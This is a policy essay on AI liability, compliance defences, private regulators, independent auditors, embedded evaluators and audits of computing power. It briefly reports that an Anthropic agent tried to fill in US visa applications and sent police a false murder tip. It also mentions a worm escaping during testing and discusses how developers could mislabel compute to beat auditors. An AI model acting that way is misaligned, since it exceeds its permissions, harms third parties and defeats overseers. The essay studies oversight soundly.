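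Customers may add to the disadvantage. A bank that uses an AI agent could be sued for what the agent does, so it would want a supplier rich enough to reimburse it. The websites in Johnson and colleagues' study faced a similar legal risk, which may be one reason they kept Google and dropped its competitors. That is the closest evidence available, but it comes from a privacy law enforced by regulators, so it is only weak evidence of how lawsuits would affect the AI market.

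Limited assets have the opposite effect, favoring poorer developers. In the earlier example, safety and expected damages together cost the richest developer $330 million, but they cost the developer with $20 billion in assets only $169 million. Liability without insurance therefore gives the poorer developer a $161 million advantage, which it gets by being more dangerous.

Compulsory insurance at a fair premium removes the poorer developer's advantage by raising only its costs. A large developer could therefore profit from the requirement, as Salop and Scheffman describe. In practice, the premium might be even higher for a newcomer with no safety record. In Texas, compulsory insurance shifted oil production from small drillers to larger ones.

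Yet the rich developer in this example gains only because its rival has to start paying for the risk it creates. A rule that raises rivals' costs is unfair if they were already as safe as the rich developer, but much easier to defend if their costs were lower because they were less safe. To tell which, a regulator has to measure how dangerous each company's models are.

Large developers don't act as if liability benefits them. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from lawsuits over "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. A company that expected lawsuits to hurt its competitors more than itself might have kept quiet. OpenAI evidently thought it had more to lose from being sued than to gain from its rivals being sued, as one would expect of a company with enough assets to be worth suing.

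## When passing a checkpoint affects liability

The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published reports on its safety practices. This is a *compliance defence*, a rule that lowers or removes a firm's liability once it has met a regulatory requirement. Under such a rule, a developer that can influence the requirement can also influence what it will owe after an accident.

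### Why use both

Shavell found that a minimum standard combined with liability often works better than either alone. In the worked example, a minimum of $150 million would raise the $20 billion developer's safety investment from $69 million to $150 million, and the richest developer would still spend $230 million for fear of being sued.

The result assumes that each firm knows its own risk, that the regulator sets the standard in the public interest and can enforce it, and that a firm that complies is still liable. Shavell defended the last assumption on the grounds that if meeting the standard excused a firm from liability, no firm would do more than the standard required, however dangerous its activity. He also opposed treating every breach of the standard as negligence, because a firm with unusually low risk might then waste money on precautions it didn't need.

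Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also favour using both liability and regulation, but because firms facing a negligence rule can't be sure how much care a court will demand. Their model leaves out bankruptcy and victims who never sue. A little uncertainty can make a firm overspend on care to leave a margin for error, while a lot can make it spend too little and hope for a lenient court.

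Suppose the richest developer sees a 70% chance that a court would accept $100 million of safety investment as reasonable care, and a 30% chance that it would demand $230 million. The developer's cheapest choice is to spend about $110 million and risk the court demanding more. If a regulator requires at least $185 million, a developer that stops there still expects to pay $47 million in damages. Another $45 million of safety investment would remove that liability, so the developer spends the full $230 million. The minimum leads the developer to invest the best amount even though it is set well below that amount, which is why Kolstad and his co-authors recommend a lower standard when liability is also in force.

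AI developers face this kind of uncertainty because there is so little case law on general-purpose models. But the argument holds only if the regulator knows roughly how much care is best and the court doesn't simply adopt the regulator's figure. If jurors treated $185 million as the definition of reasonable care, the developer would stop at that amount.

### What compliance can do in court

In most US negligence cases, following a safety regulation is only evidence of care. A jury can still find the defendant careless if a reasonable person would have done more, for example by driving below the speed limit in thick fog.

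Some states give compliance more weight. Texas courts presume that a manufacturer isn't liable for a risk if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard covering that risk. The victim can overcome the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government.

Compliance can also be a full defence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst inside a patient during heart treatment. The Supreme Court held that he could not sue over its design under state law, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device after a full review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court allowed a lawsuit over a pacemaker that reached the market through a quicker process for devices similar to existing ones. The agency spent about 1,200 hours on a full review and about 20 on a quick one, so manufacturers got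 immunity only where an outside body had examined the device closely.

Most US courts treat an unexcused violation of a safety statute as negligence in itself if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of accident that occurred. Victims must still prove that the violation caused their loss.

To compare the effects on safety investment, suppose a checkpoint requires $100 million and the richest developer complies. Without any compliance defence, its victims would be certain to win. Each form of defence lowers their chance of winning, here by invented amounts:

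| What compliance does in court | Victims' chance of winning | Safety investment | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | $230 million | 0.10% |
| Counts as evidence of care | 80% | $208 million | 0.13% |
| Creates a presumption of care | 50% | $161 million | 0.20% |
| Creates a strong presumption | 25% | $100 million | 0.37% |
| Gives full immunity | 0% | $100 million | 0.37% |

A strong presumption has the same effect as immunity. Once victims can win less than about 27% of the time, the first dollar spent above the minimum saves the developer less than a dollar in expected damages, so the developer spends only the minimum. The table somewhat understates the incentive to add safeguards under a presumption, because victims could overcome the presumption more easily if the developer had been careless. Extra safeguards would therefore lower the chance of losing in court as well as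 the chance of an accident. The Texas exception for withheld information also gives a company a reason to be candid with its regulator.

Treating breach as negligence can help to enforce the minimum, though it doesn't raise spending above it. The $20 billion developer with an even chance of paying would ignore an unenforced checkpoint, because complying would cost it $137 million, including the liability it would still expect, while doing nothing would cost $100 million. If victims were certain to win after a breach, ignoring the checkpoint would cost $169 million, and the developer would comply even without inspections or fines.

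This works less well when the developer writes the rule. California already requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. If courts also treated breaching a framework as negligence, every strict promise in it would help future plaintiffs, and company lawyers would presumably remove as many of those promises as they could.

### Choosing the rule that excuses you

Suppose a law gives a developer immunity if it follows a safety standard, and lets the developer write the standard. The developer then has no reason to demand more of itself than the law's bare minimum, say $10 million for testing and a published report. The table compares this case with others that vary who sets the standard and whether the developer is liable. When an outside body sets the standard, it sets it at $150 million. "Liable" means liable up to the value of the developer's assets.

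| Who sets the standard | After an accident, a developer that complied is | Richest developer spends | $20 billion developer spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, at $10 million | Liable | $230 million | $69 million |
| Developer, at $10 million | Immune | $10 million | $10 million |
| Outside body, at $150 million | Liable | $230 million | $150 million |
| Outside body, at $150 million | Immune | $150 million | $150 million |

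When developers control the threshold and passing gives them immunity, the result is worse than having no checkpoint. At $10 million, the risk is 0.9% and the expected harm is about $905 million. With liability alone, the expected harm would be $100 million for the richer developer and $500 million for the other.

A developer that controls the threshold but stays liable spends as much on safety as it would have without a checkpoint. That is harmless if the developer can pay for the damage and victims can prove their case, because the fear of damages motivates the care that the weak standard doesn't require. If the developer can't pay, the weak standard leaves a serious gap. California's law is close to this combination, since it lets large developers write their own thresholds of dangerous capability but gives them no immunity in return.

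Immunity under an outside standard has the opposite pattern. The $20 billion developer spends $150 million on safety with or without immunity, but the richest developer cuts its safety investment by $80 million when it has immunity. If the outside body had set the standard at $230 million, immunity would not have reduced the richest developer's investment, and the company would have gained some certainty about what the law required. But the outside body would have to keep the standard at the right level as models changed. An immune developer has little reason to invent a better safeguard than the standard requires, or to tell the regulator about a danger that might make the standard stricter.

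Immunity also makes lobbying more profitable. If the richest developer is immune, it saves $140 million by persuading the outside body to cut the standard from $150 million to $10 million. If it is still liable, the same cut saves it nothing, because it would still spend $230 million. Full liability therefore protects victims and also removes the incentive to lobby for a lower standard, at least for companies with a lot to lose.

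### Certified by a private regulator

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the most detailed proposal for immunity under an outside standard. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, wants a government commission to license several private regulators. A developer could choose to have one of them certify and audit it every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort for harm its customers caused by misusing its models.

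Ball compares an AI developer to a telephone company, which fraud victims can't sue just because the fraudster used its lines. He worries that lawyers will go after whichever company has the most money. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up, ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and he expects that anyone it harmed would have sued Anthropic, however little Anthropic was to blame. He also objects that juries without expertise would write the first real safety standards. His other objection is that lawsuits pass on a much smaller share of the money to victims than the US compensation scheme for vaccine injuries, which passes on about 85%.

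The comparison with telephones is limited because a telephone company can't easily tell a fraudster's call from any other and doesn't help plan the fraud. A developer that sells access to its model can screen for misuse, and the model may supply skills that the criminal lacks. Ball accepts that developers must bear some of the cost of misuse, and adds that telephone and power companies are among the most heavily regulated in the country.

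His safe harbour doesn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private regulator can withdraw it from a developer that stops complying. The developer also remains liable for its own use of a model, so victims of a worm that escaped during testing could still sue. It's less clear whether the holders of the hacked bank accounts could, because the user only told the model to make money, which is hardly misuse, and the developer wasn't the one using the model. A statute based on Ball's plan would have to settle this.

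Because certification is voluntary, a developer will join only if it costs less than facing liability. Suppose all the harm in the worked example came from misuse. Facing liability costs the richest developer $330 million in safety investment and expected damages, so it would accept even a $230 million standard. The $20 billion developer would accept a standard of at most $169 million, and the developer with an even chance of paying would accept at most $100 million. Immunity therefore appeals least to the developers that liability deters least. A $100 million standard could bring in all three. It would raise safety investment at the other two, but the richest would cut its own by $130 million.

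Competition between private regulators gives developers back some control of the threshold. Ball wants competition partly to stop rules from becoming steadily more complicated and expensive. But if one regulator demands $230 million and another $50 million, the richest developer saves $180 million by choosing the second. As a remedy, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which removes the protection from every company that regulator certified. A developer would then have a reason to avoid a regulator known to be lax, because it could lose its own immunity after another client's accident.

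The threat of revocation would have to be very credible. If the richest developer spent only $50 million and then lost its immunity, it would expect to pay $607 million in damages. It would still prefer the lax regulator unless it saw at least a 30% chance of losing immunity in time for the lawsuit. Revocation that applied only to later accidents would not help the victims of the catastrophe that exposed the regulator. The commission might also hesitate to remove protection from several leading companies at once, and Ball himself calls revocation a blunt instrument.

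Ball also offers weaker versions. In one, immunity covers only incidents below a limit, for example $500 million in property damage. Above the limit, the developer would have either a presumption of reasonable care that victims could rebut, or no protection. With no protection, the $100 billion accident would fall outside the safe harbour, and the richest developer would go back to spending $230 million. That is a large improvement on full immunity, but the improvement would be smaller for the $20 billion developer, so most of its incentive to take care would have to come from the private regulator's standard.

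### Bills that trade duties for protection

The Illinois bill had no equivalent of Ball's private regulator. A developer would have earned the bill's protection by publishing its own reports, which puts the bill close to the worst combination in the table. The exception for recklessness would have removed protection from some developers, but not from those that were merely careless. Illinois later enacted a frontier law based on transparency, incident reports and audits.

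California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, was closer to Ball's plan. Private bodies designated by the state would have certified developers, which could then have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury and property damage. The bill stalled in committee that year. A narrower federal bill, Senator Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025, has not become law. It would protect developers when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their models at work. The developer would have to publish documents describing the model and its instructions, and would lose the protection if it were reckless. The bill relies on professionals to judge the model's advice using the published documents. A doctor could plausibly do this when a model gives a wrong diagnosis, but it would not help strangers harmed by an AI agent.

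Ohio has had a compliance defence for cybersecurity since 2018. If customers sue a company over a data breach, it can defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to one of several recognised frameworks. The company chooses the framework, as an AI developer would choose a regulator under Ball's plan, but at least other people wrote all the frameworks.

Congress could also remove liability without mentioning it. Injured people mostly sue under state law, so a federal act that overrides state AI rules might also block some of their lawsuits. This happened to the patient with the burst catheter. The federal statute barred states from adding their own "requirements" for medical devices, and the Supreme Court decided that the word covered the duties enforced in lawsuits.

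In June 2026, a draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A Senate draft reported in September combined a similar override with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Victims' rights under either draft would depend heavily on whether the final text expressly preserved ordinary lawsuits. None of the eleven bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor by 17 September, and Congress had still not enacted a frontier AI law in early December.

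Developers are helping to write these proposals. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates protested. Those criticisms concerned the government's power to stop a model. But a weak federal standard benefits a developer more if it also displaces state lawsuits, so the clause on overriding state law deserves as much attention as the standard.

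### The exemption that Bessent rejected

Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that the government shouldn't "give these labs a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for". He repeated the charge on television a week later. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies had warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking for a "liability shield".

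No laboratory is known to have made that offer, so on the public record Bessent was wrong about Anthropic and half right about OpenAI. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026) mentions two similar requests. Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver for some safety conversations, which would leave Anthropic liable for anything its models did. OpenAI had supported the Illinois bill's protection from lawsuits over harm, but earlier in the year and not as a condition of slowing down.

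Amodei holds that complying with safety rules should not shield a company from liability, which puts him closer to Bessent than their quarrel suggests. Under that approach, Anthropic would be in the safest of the four combinations, in which an outside body sets the standard and the company remains liable. The test will be whether Anthropic's revised bill keeps companies liable even when they comply.

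David Sacks made a similar accusation but aimed it at regulation. "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability," he wrote, according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. Shavell's theory partly supports him. An approval process that replaces liability removes the reason to exceed the minimum, but one that leaves liability in place can make everyone safer. Sacks does support some rules. In 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he calls transparency and auditing standards a good idea, as long as the auditors are truly independent of the AI companies.

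In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objects to people who call for liability and then use it as an argument against regulation. He wants companies to pay for the damage they cause, but thinks lawsuits will achieve little unless new rules fit the law to AI. The gaps in current law on AI agents support his view, since Congress would probably have to legislate to close them.

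The administration has also found that it can't rely on lawsuits to learn what has gone wrong. In October, months after the events, Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent police a false tip about a murder. The White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to report such incidents and repair any damage. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) describes this instruction as the closest the administration had come to a mandate. The instruction addressed a weakness of liability, since nobody can sue over an incident they have never heard of.

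By November the same group was urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. If the limit covers only agency penalties and victims can still sue, this is a much narrower bargain than the one Bessent rejected. US aviation has long had a similar arrangement, in which a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. Unlike a general compliance defence, which rewards a company for doing the minimum, such a rule rewards it for disclosing a problem. But the report may help victims sue, so a developer that fears damages more than fines would still have a reason not to report.

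### Strict liability and open models

If policy relies mainly on lawsuits, the choice of liability rule matters more. Kahn notes that in many places strict liability already applies to the owners of dangerous animals such as tigers. Trahan's draft would extend it to AI developers. She released the draft the same day the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Trahan also co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, so she evidently sees liability and regulation as complementary.

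One argument for strict liability is that a standard of care may be too low. Strict liability also has an advantage when developers influence that standard, because it leaves them no level of care to lobby over or be certified as meeting. A developer could still lobby for a cap on damages or a narrow definition of harm, but it couldn't escape liability by writing a safety framework that is easy to meet.

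Kahn lists three drawbacks of strict liability: it might not work, it could hold back open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last fear is reasonable. A developer that must pay whenever a bank's help desk misuses its model may prefer to run the help desk itself, so that it can control the safeguards and keep the profits. Safety might improve, but the developer would then compete with the companies that now buy from it.

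The effect on open models is harder to predict. Ball argues that any liability rule would in practice be strict for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because it could always have been more careful by keeping them private. Such a developer is also less able to cover expected damages, because it gives the model away and can't raise its price as a company that sells access can. But victims find it harder to trace harm to a published model, which gives developers a reason to publish.

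Which effect is stronger probably depends on the developer. A large US company that publishes weights under its own name has assets to lose and is within reach of US courts, so even a moderate chance of the harm being traced to it might deter it from publishing. A small or foreign developer may have nothing that a US court could seize. Strict liability could then discourage open models from developers who can be made to pay damages, while models from other developers remain free to download. Bessent told the same committee that he wants more open-source models built in the United States to compete with China's, and this effect would work against that goal.

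Some evidence will soon come from Europe, where new strict liability rules for defective products apply from 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The directive covers software, including AI, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. This exemption protects a volunteer who publishes a model, but may not protect a company that releases one to attract paying customers.

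Under the directive, victims must normally prove that the product was defective, but a court will presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Compliance excuses a manufacturer only in the unusual case where the legal requirement itself caused the defect, so a developer that meets the minimum still has a reason to do more. But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial loss, so the people whose bank accounts were emptied would have to rely on some other law.

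## Taking the threshold out of the developer's hands

The safest arrangement is for an outside body to set the standard and for the developer to remain liable even if it complies. But whoever sets the standard still needs honest measurements of risk. German regulators decided how much capital banks had to hold at each level of risk, and banks held less capital by reporting less risk. A developer that measures its own risk could also underreport it, however strict the agency's threshold.

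The usual remedies take different powers away from the developer:

| Remedy | Power that moves | Access it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency that sets and updates the level | Choosing the measure, setting the level, revising the rule | Test results and training records from every large developer | It updates slowly, or hears mainly from the companies it regulates |
| Licensed testers | Taking the reading | The model, with the tools its users will have | Developers pick the most lenient tester |
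| Evaluators inside the company | Taking the reading and some of the interpretation | Training runs, internal tools, documents and staff | The company ends the arrangement or keeps the evidence secret |
| Penalties for false reports | None, but a false reading becomes riskier | Records that an inspector can check later | Fines are too small or discovery too rare |
| Protection for employees who report | None, but more people can expose a false reading | What the staff already know | Staff stay silent out of loyalty, fear or self-interest |

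### Fines and whistleblowers

The cheapest remedies leave the reading with the developer but make falsifying it riskier. In the worked example, a false reading saves the developer $381 million. If an inspector has a 10% chance of discovering it, deterrence requires a fine of more than $3.4 billion, but California's maximum is $1 million per violation. If the developer risked only one such fine, it could expect to profit from lying unless the chance of discovery exceeded 99.7%.

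Employees can make discovery much more likely. Suppose 20 people know that the reading is false, and each has a 0.5% chance of telling the authorities. They raise the chance of discovery from 10%, with the inspector alone, to 19%. If legal protection raises each person's chance of telling to 3%, the chance of discovery rises to 51%, and a fine of about $365 million is enough.

SB 53 already protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents. It bars frontier developers from punishing them for telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to also give them an anonymous way to report internally. But staff who own shares may lose a lot of money if their report stops a launch, and no statute can fully compensate them for that.

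Neither fines nor whistleblowers help much when the measurement is a matter of judgement. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was below a factor of 2. Its private estimate was only just below 2, but the statement was not a lie that an employee could have exposed. It took METR, an outsider with access to the private figures, to suggest that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", as Brinsa reports.

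### Who pays the auditor

An outside tester can do the measuring instead of the developer, but a tester that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to please the developer. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Indian factories.

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to have their emissions audited every year. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its licence for an inaccurate report. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

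Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something different. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For about half of the plants, selected by lottery, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
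- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, typically ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of the other plants to check how honest the ordinary audits were. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported pollution as within the legal limit when it was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they presumably attracted less attention than very low ones would have. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly when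 the pool paid them, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

About six months after the last audit, emissions at plants in the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. If pollution followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for those far above the limit.

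The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most, although Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. The new system made auditors report more honestly but didn't reduce avoidance, since around 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit.

In an AI version, developers would pay a levy into a common fund, and whoever ran it would assign the evaluators and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. The repeat tests would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat. Two teams measuring sulphur dioxide in a chimney with the same instruments should get roughly the same result, but two competent teams can get different results from the same AI model because one gave it better tools. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman,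 the policy chief of Hugging Face, has made the similar point that in AI agents a weaker model with better surrounding software may outperform a stronger one. The fund would therefore have to standardize the test conditions before it could pay evaluators for accuracy.

A lottery also needs enough qualified entrants. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and far fewer groups can evaluate a frontier model. But a common fund would help even with three or four evaluators, because none would depend on a developer for its next contract. Anthropic seems to agree. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, even though the company says pooled or government funding would be better.

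### Paying private regulators to stay alert

Paying inspectors from a common fund for each unsafe company they catch does not work, for reasons that Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) explain in *Both Eyes Open*.

In a *regulatory market*, the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and AI companies must buy oversight from one of them. Ball's plan for private governance is similar but voluntary. In a model of such a market, a private regulator can spend 1 unit on good tools and staff and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or spend nothing and catch nobody. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before deciding how careful to be. In the cases where regulation matters, they work safely only under a good regulator.

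Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company caught. A good regulator spends 1 unit, and its companies operate safely for fear of being caught. It therefore catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses the unit it spent. Since a bad regulator also catches nobody but spends nothing, regulators learn to stop investing, and the companies go back to operating unsafely.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator the 1.2 in advance and taking it back if the government finds that the regulator missed an unsafe company:

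| Regulator | What its companies do | Profit under a bounty | Profit when a miss costs the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Work safely | −1 | 0.2 |
| Bad | Cut corners | 0 | 0 |

The regulator now earns money for deterring bad conduct as well as for detecting it. The scheme also avoids another weakness of bounties, which give a regulator a reason to exaggerate or invent violations when its companies are behaving well.

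But the government must find out about the misses. If it discovers only half of them, a bad regulator keeps 0.6 on average, three times what a good one earns, and the advance payment has to exceed 2 for good work to earn more than bad. If it discovers one in ten, the payment has to exceed 10. The government would discover very few misses if it waited for catastrophes to reveal them. It would discover many more by having a random share of the tests repeated, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

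In the model, private regulators do better than a government that inspects companies itself. The government inspector never relaxes, so it stops all the dangerous corner-cutting but also slows companies down when the risk is too low to justify it. Private regulators give up where they can't deter anyone. Bova and colleagues count this as an advantage because it limits over-regulation, but that holds only if most of the harm falls on the companies themselves. They find that over-regulation stops being an important concern once the harm to outsiders is large enough, so the argument for private regulators is weakest for catastrophes. Good regulators in the model also abandon the companies that most need watching, those that would take a catastrophic risk under any regulator.

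### Inside Anthropic

Licensed testers usually see a model shortly before its release, which may be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage while only the company's staff are using it. Whether it does depends partly on how the company monitors the model and the staff, which an outsider can judge only from inside the company.

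METR, an outside organisation, assessed Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. EconoTimes reports that by October six METR employees had desks and company computers at Anthropic and could use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do.

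Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Accenture, whose staff will attack its models to find weaknesses and test its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and question employees directly. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

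METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, but it decides whether a passage belongs in one of them. METR may tell readers that something was redacted and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material.

These terms are better than the previous ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, but under the new terms it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This is probably because the earlier reviewers had seen only a risk report, while the later ones had seen the company's secrets. More access may therefore mean that the public sees a smaller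 share of the evidence, even as the evaluators' conclusions improve.

Amodei described the evaluators' role as verifying commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess models, which gives them no power to stop a training run or a release. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it and METR is too small for the job. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them, ties that might require an accountant to decline an audit.

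Even so, criticism can change what a company writes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, largely because of evidence that appeared after February, but found the evidence Anthropic had presented inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. But correcting a report does a company little harm, and nobody has yet seen an evaluator's objection delay a valuable model.

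Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A law could give those findings more influence without giving evaluators the final say. For example, it could impose a wait whenever evaluators report that a model has crossed a threshold, and let an agency decide when the wait ends.

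Anthropic compares its evaluators to the bank examiners who work full-time inside large US banks. The two have similar access but very different powers. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, they have a legal right to its records, and the agencies that employ them can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers. However, examiners keep most of their findings confidential, so the public learns more about Anthropic from METR than it usually learns about a bank from its examiners.

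Legal powers also accomplish little if nobody uses them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. Its supervisors had seen many of its weaknesses, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough. An AI evaluator with a formal power to halt training might hesitate in the same way, particularly if a halt cost the company millions of dollars a day and the evidence was ambiguous.

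### Auditing what the chips are doing

Some of the ambiguity disappears if auditors check how a company uses its computing power instead of how dangerous its models are. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, has designed several rules that outsiders could enforce. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offer four options:

| Option | Example of the limit | What an auditor has to judge |
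|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | Whether the company is still improving its models |
| Shares of computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes | How the company divides its computing power |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | When a model finished training, and which work counts as AI research |
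| Limit on risk | Less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month | How dangerous the company's whole operation is |

They would start with the simplest option and move towards the harder ones, choosing the second or the third but not both. The pause is a stopgap until a rule that allows training is ready.

Under the second option, the company would have to publish almost all the code and results from the 25% share, because auditors would struggle to decide whether a project was really safety research. The company could still label work on more capable models as safety research, but its rivals would benefit from what it published. With 70% reserved for customers, only 5% would remain for everything else. The government would measure how fast models were improving and adjust the shares.

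Lifland and colleagues think the limit on risk would be the best rule if regulators carried it out well, because it would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient method. But it is the hardest rule to audit, because no assessor can reliably distinguish a 0.8% monthly chance from 1.2%. A 1% monthly chance adds up to more than 11% over a year. The judgement is also so subjective that a malicious government could use the rule against a company it disliked. Any rule that a public body interprets carries this risk, but the risk is much smaller when the rule depends on a count.

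In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published in November, Dean and Larsen (2026), two members of the same group, describe how the count might be done. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the model, the data and the hours. AI and human reviewers then sort the jobs into those that could make its models more capable and those that couldn't. Every two weeks or so, the company publishes the totals, its methods and an estimate of the error, and an outside auditor checks the disclosure. In their illustration, a company that is not pacing itself uses 66% of its computing power to develop more capable models, while one that is pacing itself uses 20% for that and 51% to serve customers.

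Dean and Larsen admit that this basic version would not withstand a determined company, which might mislabel research or do some of it on computers outside the audit. With extra measures, they argue, auditors could hold the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported using 20% might be using 26%, almost a third more than it admitted. Auditors could therefore distinguish a company that had slowed down from one that hadn't, but they could not enforce a limit of exactly 20%. The estimate is also untested, because no company has yet run the full audit against people trying to beat it.

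Part of the scheme resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat. Each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had not labelled as capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their computing power. If the company had mislabelled 10% of that work, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If it had mislabelled 2%, the chance would be only 45%, but it would rise to 91% over four disclosures. Somebody would still have to recognise that the project was mislabelled.

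The scheme also relies on penalties. Dean and Larsen want companies to put the disclosure in their SB 53 frameworks at first, and later in financial reports or another document where a false statement carries serious liability. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the numbers to protect themselves, which would help against misreporting that the leadership doesn't know about.

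### Can an agency do the job?

Someone still has to set the limit, license the auditors and decide what happens when a company exceeds the limit. A public agency is the natural choice, but critics doubt that it would have the necessary expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) starts from the premise that frontier companies hold much of that expertise. Even the specialists are unsure of their methods. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) found many open questions about the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators.

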